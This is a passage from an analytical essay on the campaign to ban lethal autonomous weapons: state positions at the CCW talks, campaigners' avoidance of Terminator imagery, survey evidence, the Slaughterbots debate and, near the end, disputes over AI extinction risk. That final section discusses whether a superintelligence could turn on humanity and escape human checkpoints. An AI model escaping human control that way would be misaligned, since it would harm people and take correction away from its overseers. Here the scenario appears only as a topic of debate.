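|---|---|---|
| Russia | No working samples, and existing law was enough | Existing law is enough, and no "negotiations" |
| United States | Too early even for a definition, and autonomy could make strikes more accurate | Five years of talks on optional guidelines |
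| United Kingdom | The weapons did not and might never exist, and existing law was enough | Resisted binding rules |
| Turkey | Hesitated over a ban because the weapons were "hypothetical" | Resisted binding rules |
| France | A preventive prohibition was premature | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Egypt | The weapons did not exist, so banning them should be easy | Negotiations with a fixed end date |
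| Mexico | A ban would be preventive, since the weapons did not exist | A binding protocol, with a draft in 2027 |

(The recent entries for the United Kingdom and Turkey rest on the two unnamed EU diplomats, who did not give those governments' reasons.)

Egypt and Mexico wanted a ban both when they thought the weapons did not exist and later. Russia opposed one throughout. Governments on both sides had accepted that the weapons did not exist, so that alone can't have determined the position of any of the three. Each also needed a belief about the drawbacks of a ban or the adequacy of existing law, and that belief did not depend on whether the weapons existed.

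Russia and Britain had also said all along that existing law was sufficient. A government that loses one of its two reasons for a position can reasonably keep the position, and doing so does not by itself make the lost reason a pretext. The reason would be a pretext if the government had not believed it, or had known that losing it would not change its position. Russia's request in 2018 to leave existing systems out of the discussion is some evidence that it knew this. There is no comparable evidence about Britain, which may simply have been wrong about how fast the technology would develop.

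The charge of pretext fits the United States least well. By 2017 it was already arguing mainly that autonomy had military benefits. Its opposition in 2026 followed from that argument, and the new command suggests that the Pentagon believed it.

If any government changed its mind because of evidence from the battlefield, France is the most likely one. In 2026 it was willing to accept a document with some binding parts. It may have been waiting to see what the weapons were like, or it may have been looking for a compromise among its European partners, and the reports from Geneva do not show which. Battlefield use cannot explain Brazil's change, because Brazil had joined the supporters of a ban by November 2017, well before anyone reported autonomous weapons in Gaza or Ukraine.

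Of the states opposed to binding rules, Turkey is the hardest to defend. In 2016 it said its difficulty was that the weapons were hypothetical. A Turkish company has since built the Kargu-2 drone, and Turkey reportedly still resists binding rules. Either its original reason was never the important one, or it gained a new reason once it had an industry. Campaigners had predicted the second, arguing that states would be less willing to renounce the weapons once they had them. Russia, the United States and Israel do not support that prediction in the same way, because they opposed a ban both before and after such weapons were in use.

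If keeping a conclusion after its premise has been reversed is a sign of bad faith, the charge of pretext also applies to the campaigners who make it. In 2016 they said that states should act at once because the weapons did not exist yet and would be much harder to ban later. By 2025 they were giving the weapons' use as the reason to act at once.

The campaign has a good defence, because preventing a harm and stopping one are both reasons to want a rule, and it did change its demand from a pre-emptive ban to a mixture of prohibition and regulation. But Russia could defend itself in a similar way, since a government that believes existing law is enough has no more reason to want a new treaty once the weapons are in use than before. To answer that argument, campaigners have to show where existing law fails.

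## Why campaigners avoided Terminator imagery

Campaigners can show where existing law fails only if their audience accepts that the subject is real. For several years, the organisations best placed to run a campaign doubted they would find such an audience, because armed robots made people think of films, usually *The Terminator* (1984), in which a computer network turns on humanity and sends humanoid machines to kill the survivors.

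The main study of how campaigners dealt with this problem is *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2016), by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts. She interviewed leading advocates in depth and took part in key campaign events as an observer. Other scholars had often asserted that popular culture influences global policy but had rarely watched people make that policy.

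Carpenter's study has some limits. Her interviewees were explaining decisions after they knew how the campaign had turned out, and an observer cannot hear what campaigners tell governments in private. She also took a side on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, calling the complaint that the campaign used sensational language one of the "more specious" criticisms of it. Her study came out in March 2016, before the formal talks began, so it cannot show whether campaigners kept to the same approach later.

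### How the issue came to look like fiction

Carpenter uses the term *science-fictionalization* for treating an issue as fantasy, so that whoever raises it looks unserious. With autonomous weapons, the process went roughly like this:

1. Armies and engineers worked on real machines that resembled machines in well-known films.
2. Journalists used the films to explain the machines. By 2007 they were already mentioning *The Terminator* and the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in reports on military robotics.
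3. People came to associate the whole issue with entertainment.
4. Established organisations stayed away from it to protect their reputations.
5. The concern was left to a few academics, which probably made it look more eccentric still.

Science-fictionalization is harder to answer than the non-existence argument because nobody in this sequence has to claim that the weapons are impossible. A working sample would refute the claim that no samples exist, but it might only remind a journalist of the film.

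The scientists who first raised the alarm based their concerns on the laws of war. In 2008 the roboticist Noel Sharkey told reporters that he could see no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from non-combatants, as those laws require. A year later he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose mission statement did not mention science fiction. But when ICRAC members asked disarmament organisations for help, they were turned down. Carpenter explains in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an essay for the political science website Good Authority, that the organisations feared people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears.

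The refusals came before the campaign's public launch in 2013, six years after scientists had first raised the alarm. A small NGO can run only a limited number of campaigns, so a worry about science fiction may have been partly a polite way of saying "not now". But a fear of looking foolish, unlike a shortage of staff, explains why the first NGO statement on the weapons included a reply to sceptics. It conceded that "some may dismiss" autonomous military robots as science fiction, and then insisted that they were coming ever closer.

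Several of these organisations later criticised governments for treating the weapons as too remote to regulate, although disarmament groups had once treated them as too remote to campaign on. The judgements differ slightly, since an NGO may believe a danger is real but not campaign on it because it doubts anyone will listen, while a government that calls a weapon hypothetical is making a claim about the weapon. But the organisations' own history shows how easily sensible people can assume a weapon is a long way off because it sounds like something from a film.

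In Good Authority, Carpenter traces the campaigners' concern to real military robotics, which they saw as increasingly removing people from targeting decisions. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2012. Article 36 compared autonomous weapons to existing munitions that a sensor sets off when a victim comes near. Those munitions seldom allow anyone to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Human Rights Watch examined what trends in military robotics meant for the laws of war.

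### The accusations of 2013 and 2014

Campaigners had expected people to accuse them of scaremongering, and Gregory McNeal did so in *Forbes* in February 2013, two months before the campaign's public launch. He wrote that Human Rights Watch's approach relied on "scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages" about legally, morally and technically complex issues. He thought the "killer robots meme" was central to the organisation's expert analysis as well as its publicity.

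Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that the label could be a scare tactic only if it made people more afraid, and her own survey had found that it made almost no difference. Her survey is good evidence about the label's effect but not about what campaigners intended, since they could have tried to scare people and failed. On their intentions, she could only report what people in the campaign had told her, that they chose the label to interest the media. She accepted that they simplified their message in press releases, as all good campaigns do, and kept the detail for their reports. That is a fair answer to McNeal's complaint about complexity, provided the reports contain the detail. *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report from Human Rights Watch, made a long, sober legal argument.

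The next accusations came at the first CCW meeting on the weapons, in May 2014, from experts addressing the delegates. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, said that the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Arkin had argued for years that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. That was also a forecast about machines nobody had built. If it is hype to predict that such machines will kill the wrong people, it is hard to see why the opposite prediction is not. Arkin could reply that he was doing research to find out, which is a reasonable defence of his own work but does not show that the campaigners were wrong.

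Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slideshow with an image from *Terminator 2*, then said he would take an "objective" view of the weapons rather than "demonizing" them. Carpenter, who was there, took this as veiled criticism of the NGOs. Melzer may also have been referring to newspapers. Either way, by showing the image and then promising to be objective, he implied that others had been basing their arguments on the film.

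According to Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop on the floor of that meeting. The speakers who brought up science fiction favoured the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign's case as hype. Carpenter's finding covers only a single week, in the setting where campaigners had most reason to watch their words. Campaigners who avoided the films in front of 87 delegations might still have used them on a website.

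Reporters outside the talks were less careful. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. In a report carried by the Taipei Times (2014), Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that inanimate machines could not understand the value of life. The reporter then wrote that a Samsung sentry robot in South Korea was perhaps the closest thing to the "Terminator-type killing machine" of Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. A reader who remembered only the Terminator comparison could easily have attributed it to Goose.

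### Words, a logo and a friendly robot

Campaigners used different vocabulary for governments and the public. They spoke to diplomats and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and distinction, "situational awareness" (a commander's grasp of what is happening around an attack) and meaningful human control. They used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, then moved quickly to the technology and the law. They described this to Carpenter as "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue.

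Campaigners also chose their branding carefully, according to Good Authority, because they wanted to separate the issue from Hollywood. The logo was a plain design of gears and crosshairs, without a robot's beady eyes. The mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham, which made it hard to claim that campaigners hated robots or wanted people to fear them. That mattered because many of the experts the campaign needed built robots for a living.

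The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, repeatedly said that the campaign was not about the Terminator. "We said in our first press release that we're not talking about the Terminator," she told Carpenter, and she blamed "silly headlines" on media that did not yet treat the issue maturely. She put it more cheerfully to the public, saying "we love robots. Just don't weaponize them."

The campaign knew that denying a comparison also reminds people of it. But Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, thought that science fiction was "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it, and he recommended getting it out of the way before turning to the real world. Campaigners therefore mentioned The Terminator to disown it, and did not use it as evidence or illustration.

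Campaigners disowned the Terminator imagery in two ways that do not fit together well. Wareham and Sharkey said that the film showed the wrong machine, since the real danger was a computer-directed weapon with no will of its own. The first NGO statement said instead that what people called science fiction was coming closer, which treats fiction as a slightly early forecast. The first argument holds even if the Terminator is pure fantasy, but the second raises the question of how close the machine really is, which Russia and Britain were asking in Geneva.

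### Exceptions to the restraint

The most obvious exception is the name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A name like the Campaign for Human Control of Weapons would not have reminded people of films, but few newspapers would have covered it. Carpenter argues that journalists had been sensationalising the subject long before the campaign existed, and that the name was a response to this hype. Garlasco compared the choice to advice from *Game of Thrones* to take a name that others call you and wear it as armour.

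This explains why the name was useful, but it was still not a restrained name. A reader of Duck of Minerva raised the better objection, that "comic-book like language" would help people with an interest in belittling the issue. The reader worried that the name would make the weapons seem silly, while McNeal had complained that it made them frightening. Disarmament groups had declined to take up the issue a few years earlier partly because they feared it would look silly. By 2012 campaigners had evidently decided that attention was worth the risk. They relied on their technical language to reassure diplomats, who could still come across the name in newspapers and on the campaigners' own leaflets.

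Some member organisations evoked science fiction much more directly than the coalition's name did. In May 2014, as the first Geneva meeting ended, Amnesty International published *Stopping the killer robots before its too late*. It opens with imagined scenes of "Terminator-like automatons" killing civilians in a distant war and "Robocop-like police" firing on peaceful protesters, and it closes with a warning about a "Sci-Fi dystopia where killer robots run amok". Amnesty, one of the coalition's best-known members, was using these films to attract readers in the same week that campaigners kept them out of their statements to delegates.

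In between, Amnesty makes much the same case as other campaigners. It says that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, describes real projects such as the British Taranis drone, and sets out objections from human rights law and the laws of war. This follows Garlasco's advice to deal with the films first and then discuss the real world. But Amnesty does not disown the films, writing that such scenes might be Hollywood fantasy but that robots able to target and kill "won't be science fiction for much longer". The page would have given critics better evidence that the campaign exploited science fiction than anything Carpenter heard on the floor.

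Wareham was not entirely consistent either. In February 2014 the campaign's own website published her piece "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". On 7 May, the week before the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch published another, "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter defends people associated with the campaign whose articles had lurid headlines, arguing that newspaper editors usually write the headlines and that several authors were dismayed by them. That is true of newspapers, but it is a weaker defence of titles on the campaign's and Human Rights Watch's own websites. The second title also uses the "coming closer" argument, which is hard to reconcile with Wareham's insistence that the campaign was not talking about the Terminator.

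Later publicity avoided Terminator imagery more consistently than it avoided fear. The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, showed swarms of tiny drones rather than humanoid robots. In November 2021 Amnesty and the campaign released Escape the Scan, an Instagram and Facebook filter that they also displayed at a shopping centre in east London. Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots* promised "a terrifying glimpse" of the possible future of war, policing and border control, and quoted Verity Coyle's warning that "we are stumbling into a nightmare scenario". The filter showed facial recognition, movement sensors and attacks without meaningful human control, all of which Amnesty International (2021) described as aspects of weapons already in development. McNeal's complaint about scare tactics fits the filter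 better than it fitted *Losing Humanity*. It would be harder to dismiss the filter as science fiction, because facial recognition and movement sensors are ordinary products.

Some people found even the campaign's branding closer to fiction than Carpenter suggests. Fat Beehive, the design agency that later modernised it, called the old brand dated, with "a dystopian feel", and said it was aimed only at young men such as gamers. The agency had a reason to criticise the design it was replacing, and the brand may have changed since 2014. But Carpenter's account of the logo relies largely on what campaigners meant it to convey, while the agency described how it looked to a newcomer.

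### What the campaign told its own members

Avoiding Terminator imagery may not have been a firm rule, since the social media chapter of the campaign's instructions for new members doesn't mention the Terminator. Hunt (2019) compiled the first version of those instructions, *Campaigner's Kit*, in March 2019. The chapter recommends attractive pictures and the hashtag #killerrobots, allows for humour, and warns that a post in bad taste can spread for the wrong reasons.

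The February 2020 update of Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* has a new chapter on the media by Clare Conboy, the campaign's communications manager. She suggests stunts that will make good photographs, and her sample notice to journalists advertises one at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin "featuring a robot and campaigners". She gives no instruction about which images of robots to avoid, but she does tell campaigners to bear in mind their audience's preconceptions and to check whether an outlet's coverage is likely to "confuse the issue". She also warns that "scandal or impending doom" may intrigue people but won't inspire them to act, and recommends adding some hope and something for them to do. This is a practical objection to frightening people, and it would apply equally to a frightening picture that was accurate.

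The 2020 kit is more explicit about wording. In another new chapter, on soldiers and veterans, John MacBride and Lode Dewaegheneire advise caution with the term "killer robots", which military people may not know or accept. They prefer the CCW's "lethal autonomous weapons systems" because it better describes what the campaign wants to prohibit. They also tell campaigners to stress that the campaign does not oppose AI or robotics, and does not want to ban drones or automatic defensive systems under significant human control. This advice would help correct the impression that the campaign is about the Terminator.

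The kit also shows campaigners using both vocabularies for a single event. It reprints an open letter that Belgian scientists signed in 2017, which uses the term "fully autonomous weapon systems" and never "killer robots". It then provides a model press release for publicising such a letter, with "killer robots" in the headline and a section called "Machines that kill people". Scientists could sign a sober text while journalists still got a usable headline. This arrangement is sensible, but a signatory who disliked the headline might have felt a little used.

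The lack of a written ban on Terminator images suggests that the restraint was mainly a practice of the campaign's leading spokespeople. These chapters contain no such rule for members running national campaigns elsewhere, and Amnesty had ignored the practice from the start. The lack of a ban does not refute Carpenter's account of 2012 to 2014, because a small group of experienced people in Geneva can keep to a habit without writing it down, and by 2019 it may have seemed too obvious to mention.

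Some members chose pictures of real military projects. Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) used the British Ministry of Defence's own computer graphic of a future aircraft on the cover of their report for UNA-UK, and explained inside that "killer robots" was a colloquial term. Like the robots in films, the aircraft had not been built, but the ministry had drawn it and so could hardly complain that campaigners had got the idea from Hollywood.

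*Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policy makers from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, likewise kept the popular name and immediately defined it as meaning autonomous weapon systems. The guide still warns of "a dehumanised future where machines are tasked to kill". More recently the coalition has tried to talk less about the future by presenting autonomous weapons as the extreme case of what it calls "digital dehumanisation", in which machines reduce people to data and then make decisions about them. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist member of the coalition, explained in SGI (2023) that this approach presents the issue as a current one rather than an "abstract, futuristic problem".

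Pointing to systems that people already live with answers the charge of speculation better than any choice of logo could. The 2020 kit cites research in which face-analysis software made errors on about a third of dark-skinned women. Such errors are a good reason to worry about a weapon that relies on similar software, but campaigners still have to show that an army would build such a weapon and use it without correcting the fault.

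Campaigners have had less success in changing the pictures that other people use. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024), from the AutoNorms research project on autonomous weapons, describes humanoid robots holding guns, pressing nuclear buttons or marching like soldiers with angry faces. These images were still common in news reports and research publications. AutoNorms objects that they make machines seem to have emotions or consciousness. Sharkey had made much the same objection at the campaign's launch eleven years earlier.

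## Whether science fiction shaped opinion or harmed the campaign

Campaigners kept the Terminator out of their speeches because they expected the comparison to discredit them. Critics such as Gregory McNeal thought scary imagery was helping the campaign by turning people against the weapons. Survey researchers have tested the critics' belief several times, but the campaigners' belief is much harder to test because it concerns what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned killer robots.

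### Whether public opposition comes from films

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studied the campaign, tested the effect of its wording in 2013. She asked 1,000 Americans, through the polling company YouGov, how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a question in dry military language about weapons, and half read one about "lethal robots". A second question, about a campaign for a ban, used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly opposed them.

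In Good Authority, Carpenter describes a University of Massachusetts survey from May 2013, probably the same one, that also asked people which blockbusters they had seen, including *The Terminator*. A random half answered the film questions before giving their view of the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. People who had just been thinking about films were not significantly more hostile to the weapons, though they should have been if films were behind the opposition. Nor were people who had seen such films. Most opponents gave moral reasons. They wanted a human to make the ethical judgement and answer for mistakes, or they feared that a tyrant could use the machines.

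These results rule out a large effect but not a small one. With 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The survey also tested only the effect of reminding people of the films. Someone who already thinks of the Terminator when a pollster mentions weapons that choose their own targets doesn't need reminding. Nobody could find a comparison group of Americans who had grown up without such films. People may also give a respectable moral reason for a fear they picked up from films.

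In 2018 Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in the journal *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority. They again used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, half of whom answered questions about films first. Neither the "killer robots" label nor the film questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the film questions strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans.

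The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Having seen *The Terminator* does not make someone a science fiction fan, so a comparison of people who had and hadn't seen it could miss what Young and Carpenter found by looking at *how much* science fiction people had watched. An effect on a small group also nearly disappears in an average. If a tenth of respondents became 20 points more hostile, the whole sample would move by only two points, which a survey of this size could not detect. (The design and sample size are so similar that the 2018 results may come from the 2013 answers. If so, they are one piece of evidence, analysed twice.)

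The finding about fans is open to doubt because fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their view of robots. The fans' response to the reminder is better evidence because the reminder was randomly assigned, but it comes from a small part of the sample. Young and Carpenter conclude that "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves" explain the opposition better than scaremongering does. Their results support the claim about scaremongering, but a survey cannot establish whether the fears are legitimate.

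Wording does affect support when it includes information about the weapon. Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, explained on Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rose when he presented autonomous weapons as more necessary. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such surveys, reports an American experiment of this kind from 2015. Support was 61% when the question described the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41% when it described them as offensive and no more effective.

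Carpenter objected that all of Horowitz's added scenarios favoured the weapons. If researchers had instead described weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians, she wrote in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Horowitz "would have been the first to cry foul". The objection holds against using his figures to measure public opinion, but he was measuring how far an argument could move people. His work also helps her case in one respect, because it shows that Americans could change their minds about these weapons, so the lack of response to the words "killer robots" was not just stubbornness. A shift of 20 points would have been obvious in her survey.

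Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which they describe in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* People in all four countries responded in similar ways to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The risk of hitting the wrong target is one of the campaign's legal arguments, and people can understand it without having seen a science fiction film.

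*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a newer survey, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These questions did not mention films or killer robots. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The public may therefore be less hostile than Carpenter's figures suggest, at least towards a system described as defensive.

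Jungherr and colleagues also asked about the dangers of AI in general, including loss of control and existential threats to humanity. People who worried more about these dangers were slightly more willing to accept military AI, even the fully autonomous system. If a Terminator-style fear of AI were behind the opposition, they should have been less willing. But people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions did tend to reject the autonomous system. The survey cannot show which belief causes which, and the worried respondents may have wanted their own army to have a dangerous technology before somebody else's did.

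Many people nevertheless say that fiction has influenced them. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. Asked whether popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulating such weapons, 57% of Indians, 51% of Americans and 39% of the French said yes, while about half of the Japanese were unsure. But when asked how, half of the Indians and 42% of the Americans didn't know.

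People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and these respondents had just answered three questions about stories of AI in war. Those who explained their answers often worried about malfunctions or about people misusing the weapons, and Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator image may matter less than many assume. Fiction can also influence people in sensible ways. One American wrote that such stories "let us imagine possible scenarios and prepare for them".

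So films may well have had some effect, particularly on fans. There is much less evidence for McNeal's accusation, since the "killer robots" label he called a scare tactic does not seem to have made people more afraid.

### Whether the imagery hurt the campaign in Geneva

Films could still have damaged the campaign by giving governments an easy way to dismiss it. Solovyeva and Hynek make this argument in *When stigmatization does not work* (*AI & Society*, 2023). They wanted to explain why the campaign had no treaty after ten years, even though campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had succeeded sooner.

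Solovyeva and Hynek argue that "over-securitization" weakened the campaign. To *securitize* an issue is to present it as an existential threat that requires emergency measures, and campaigners overdo this when they make the threat look more urgent than an expert discussion would justify. Campaigners simplified the complicated category of autonomous weapons to get the public's attention. As scientists, companies, officials and journalists joined in, they described the threat in increasingly different ways. Supporters also linked the weapons to other fears, such as weapons of mass destruction and an AI that turns on humanity, while journalists added pictures of the Terminator. According to Solovyeva and Hynek, all this gave the campaign more supporters but left it with a vague and exaggerated threat that opponents could easily dismiss.

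They show convincingly that supporters contradicted one another. Some defined killer robots as weapons that kill people, while others used definitions broad enough to cover a system that only shoots down missiles. The peace organisation PAX said that killer robots did not exist yet, but a campaigning website said they were "already here". A diplomat who wanted to know what the treaty would cover could reasonably have found this frustrating.

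The evidence that science fiction harmed the campaign is weaker. The best example is a 2020 remark by Christopher Ford, then a US Assistant Secretary of State, that activists had built their message around "evocative 'Skynet' imagery". (Skynet is the computer network in *The Terminator*.) If that was what they meant by killer robots, he asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" Ford's government opposed a treaty, and he was using the film to belittle the campaign, as campaigners had feared. But his government had argued since 2017 that autonomy could make strikes more accurate, and it would be unlikely to have dropped that argument if the campaign had chosen a plainer name.

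Solovyeva and Hynek accept that it was mostly the mass media that linked autonomous weapons to the Terminator, against the campaign's wishes. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said he had tried to talk journalists out of using the picture and had "failed miserably". Carpenter had also written, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, that most of the science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers. If so, Ford was blaming campaigners largely for pictures that other people used, and more restraint by the campaigners might not have helped much.

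The article also quotes Russia's complaint about the lack of sample weapons and China's about the lack of a definition to show how imprecision slowed the talks. Neither passage mentions science fiction. The complaints are decent evidence that vagueness gave opponents something to object to, though Russia and China had their own reasons for wanting a narrow definition.

Solovyeva and Hynek use discourse analysis, comparing what people said and how they said it. They chose statements they considered representative and call their collection "not exhaustive". This method can show that people made an argument, but not how often they made it or whether it changed a government's decision. Finding out whether it changed a decision would require diplomats' instructions or candid interviews with them. The method also doesn't separate the effect of science fiction imagery from that of the weapons' military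 value, which gave powerful states a much better reason to resist a ban than they had with blinding lasers.

Blinding lasers are an awkward comparison for another reason. Most governments had once thought that they too were science fiction, yet states banned them within a decade. A futuristic reputation can delay a treaty without being fatal to it. The campaign's later record points the same way. It still had "killer robots" in its name at the 2026 Review Conference, where a clear majority backed a protocol and its main opponents argued that existing law was enough. (It might have won that support sooner under another name, but nobody can know.)

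American defence officials have used the same imagery without anyone concluding that their concerns were imaginary. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", and Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds (2023) argues in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that people who picture superintelligent robots may overlook the software that already sorts data and helps officers choose targets. This may be a more serious problem for campaigners than ridicule.

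Solovyeva and Hynek suggest replacing the campaign's approach with a more expert debate that aims for the lowest common denominator. But governments had been holding expert discussions in Geneva since 2014, and the consensus rule already pushed them towards whatever the most reluctant state would accept. Following this advice would probably have changed little.

### *Slaughterbots*

The film *Slaughterbots* is a fairer test of what happens when supporters of a ban deliberately use fiction. The Future of Life Institute, which also works on the risk of human extinction from AI, made it with Russell. The institute released it in November 2017, during the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts, and the campaign showed it at an event during the talks. In the film, tiny drones with cameras, facial recognition and explosives hunt people down and kill them. Russell says at the end that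 the drones only combine and miniaturise existing technology.

Some viewers thought the campaign had made the film. Cobb (2017) said so in *The serious stuff*, a post on a blog about evolution. The old complaint about scaremongering also resurfaced. Portside reposted an article from The Conversation under the heading "Overactive Imagination Risks Panic and Distress".

The best-known critic was Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film, which by then had over two million views, worked well as "propaganda" but failed as an argument for a ban. He did not dispute that somebody could build such a drone. He doubted that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would find a defence, and that terrorists would get hold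 of them in large numbers. (He was not against science fiction as such. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, found more than fifteen references to it in his book *Army of None*.)

The film's makers published a reply, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces its conclusion. They still thought it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", meaning that a few people could kill a great many by launching more of them. They argued that an arms race would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to groups without comparable restraints. They also said that the historical record contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive.

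Scharre responded that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible. He wrote in CNAS (2018) that they differed as much over sociology, politics and how institutions react to technology as over science and engineering. In his last contribution, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he noted that several non-state groups had launched mass drone attacks in the previous few weeks. These attacks made one part of the film more believable, though drones used in a mass attack do not necessarily choose their own victims.

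Scharre therefore objected to the film's forecast of the weapon's effects, and he could be specific because the film told a definite story. A critic can ask who manufactured the drones and why nobody stopped them, but a newspaper's picture of a metal skeleton contains no claims to check. But the story drew attention away from the campaign's main legal argument, which concerned armies that could not tell soldiers from civilians. A treaty does not bind terrorists, so it could prevent the film's massacres only by stopping states and manufacturers from producing the drones in quantity.

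There is little sign that the film hurt the campaign in Geneva. Russia had submitted its paper on the lack of working samples before the session opened, so the paper was not a response to the film's release. The session ended inconclusively, but more states supported a ban by then than in 2016. There is not enough evidence to attribute either result to the film.

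## Campaigners' charge of speculation against existential-risk advocates

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped to found the robot arms control committee ICRAC, told Carpenter that it had been a "conscious decision" to leave out the "Skynet" fear that machines would turn on humanity. Campaigners could have left it out because they thought it was nonsense, or because they thought it was possible but useless for persuading military lawyers. By 2023 some people in and around the campaign were publicly arguing against the fear.

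### Who makes the charge

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, provoked them with a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported over 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

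Noel Sharkey, who co-founded ICRAC and spoke at the campaign's launch, wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of comments for journalists, that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed the worry on people believing hype. He was more concerned about the AI systems in policing, recruitment and airports that researchers had shown to be inaccurate and prejudiced, and said that looking for "risks that don't yet exist or might never exist" distracted from those systems. Sharkey commented as an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield and did not mention the campaign.

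Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Amnesty International joined more than 100 civil society groups in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced AI systems, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Three other organisations coordinated the letter, so the wording may not be Amnesty's. But David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty's technology programme were harsher that week in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, writing that the summit had given a platform to an "alarmist narrative" in which a "Terminator-style rise of machines" drove the discussion. Amnesty had used the same image nine years earlier,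 when it opened its own page on killer robots with "Terminator-like automatons".

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face-analysis software, wrote in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) that the campaign dealt with potentially fatal uses of AI without making the "hyperbolic jump" to sentient machines that destroy humanity. She supported the campaign but did not speak for it.

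The coalition itself does not seem to have made this charge. No known statement by Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 or ICRAC as an organisation calls extinction warnings speculative, although one may exist. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that it was working to counter "threats to humanity and human dignity". Its speaker also quoted the UN Secretary-General's warning that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". The speech was about weapons and targeting software, and did not criticise people who worry about extinction.

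Two other prominent members have also made no known statement on extinction. *WILPF submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on artificial intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) opposes all military use of AI, partly because of its effects on privacy and the environment and the danger of war profiteering. In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, Laura Nolan, an engineer and ICRAC member who resigned from Google over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, objects to autonomous weapons on the technical ground that all software has bugs. Someone could accept either argument whether they think extinction is likely or find the idea absurd.

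Between them, Sharkey, Amnesty and Buolamwini suggest four objections to extinction warnings: that extinction is improbable, that nobody has evidence for it, that talking about it draws attention away from people AI already harms, and that talking about it serves AI companies. Researchers outside the campaign have argued for most of these at greater length.

### Whether extinction is improbable

Sharkey's comment was too short to explain why he saw no threat. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* does give reasons. Richards and two other academics in Montreal wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google.

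They say one species has caused the extinction of another by competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming it, or altering the environment it needed. They argue that AI does none of these things to people. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and repairs, so a *superintelligence*, an AI better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would presumably see that it needed them and keep them alive. It could manage without people only if somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that connects them. That would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

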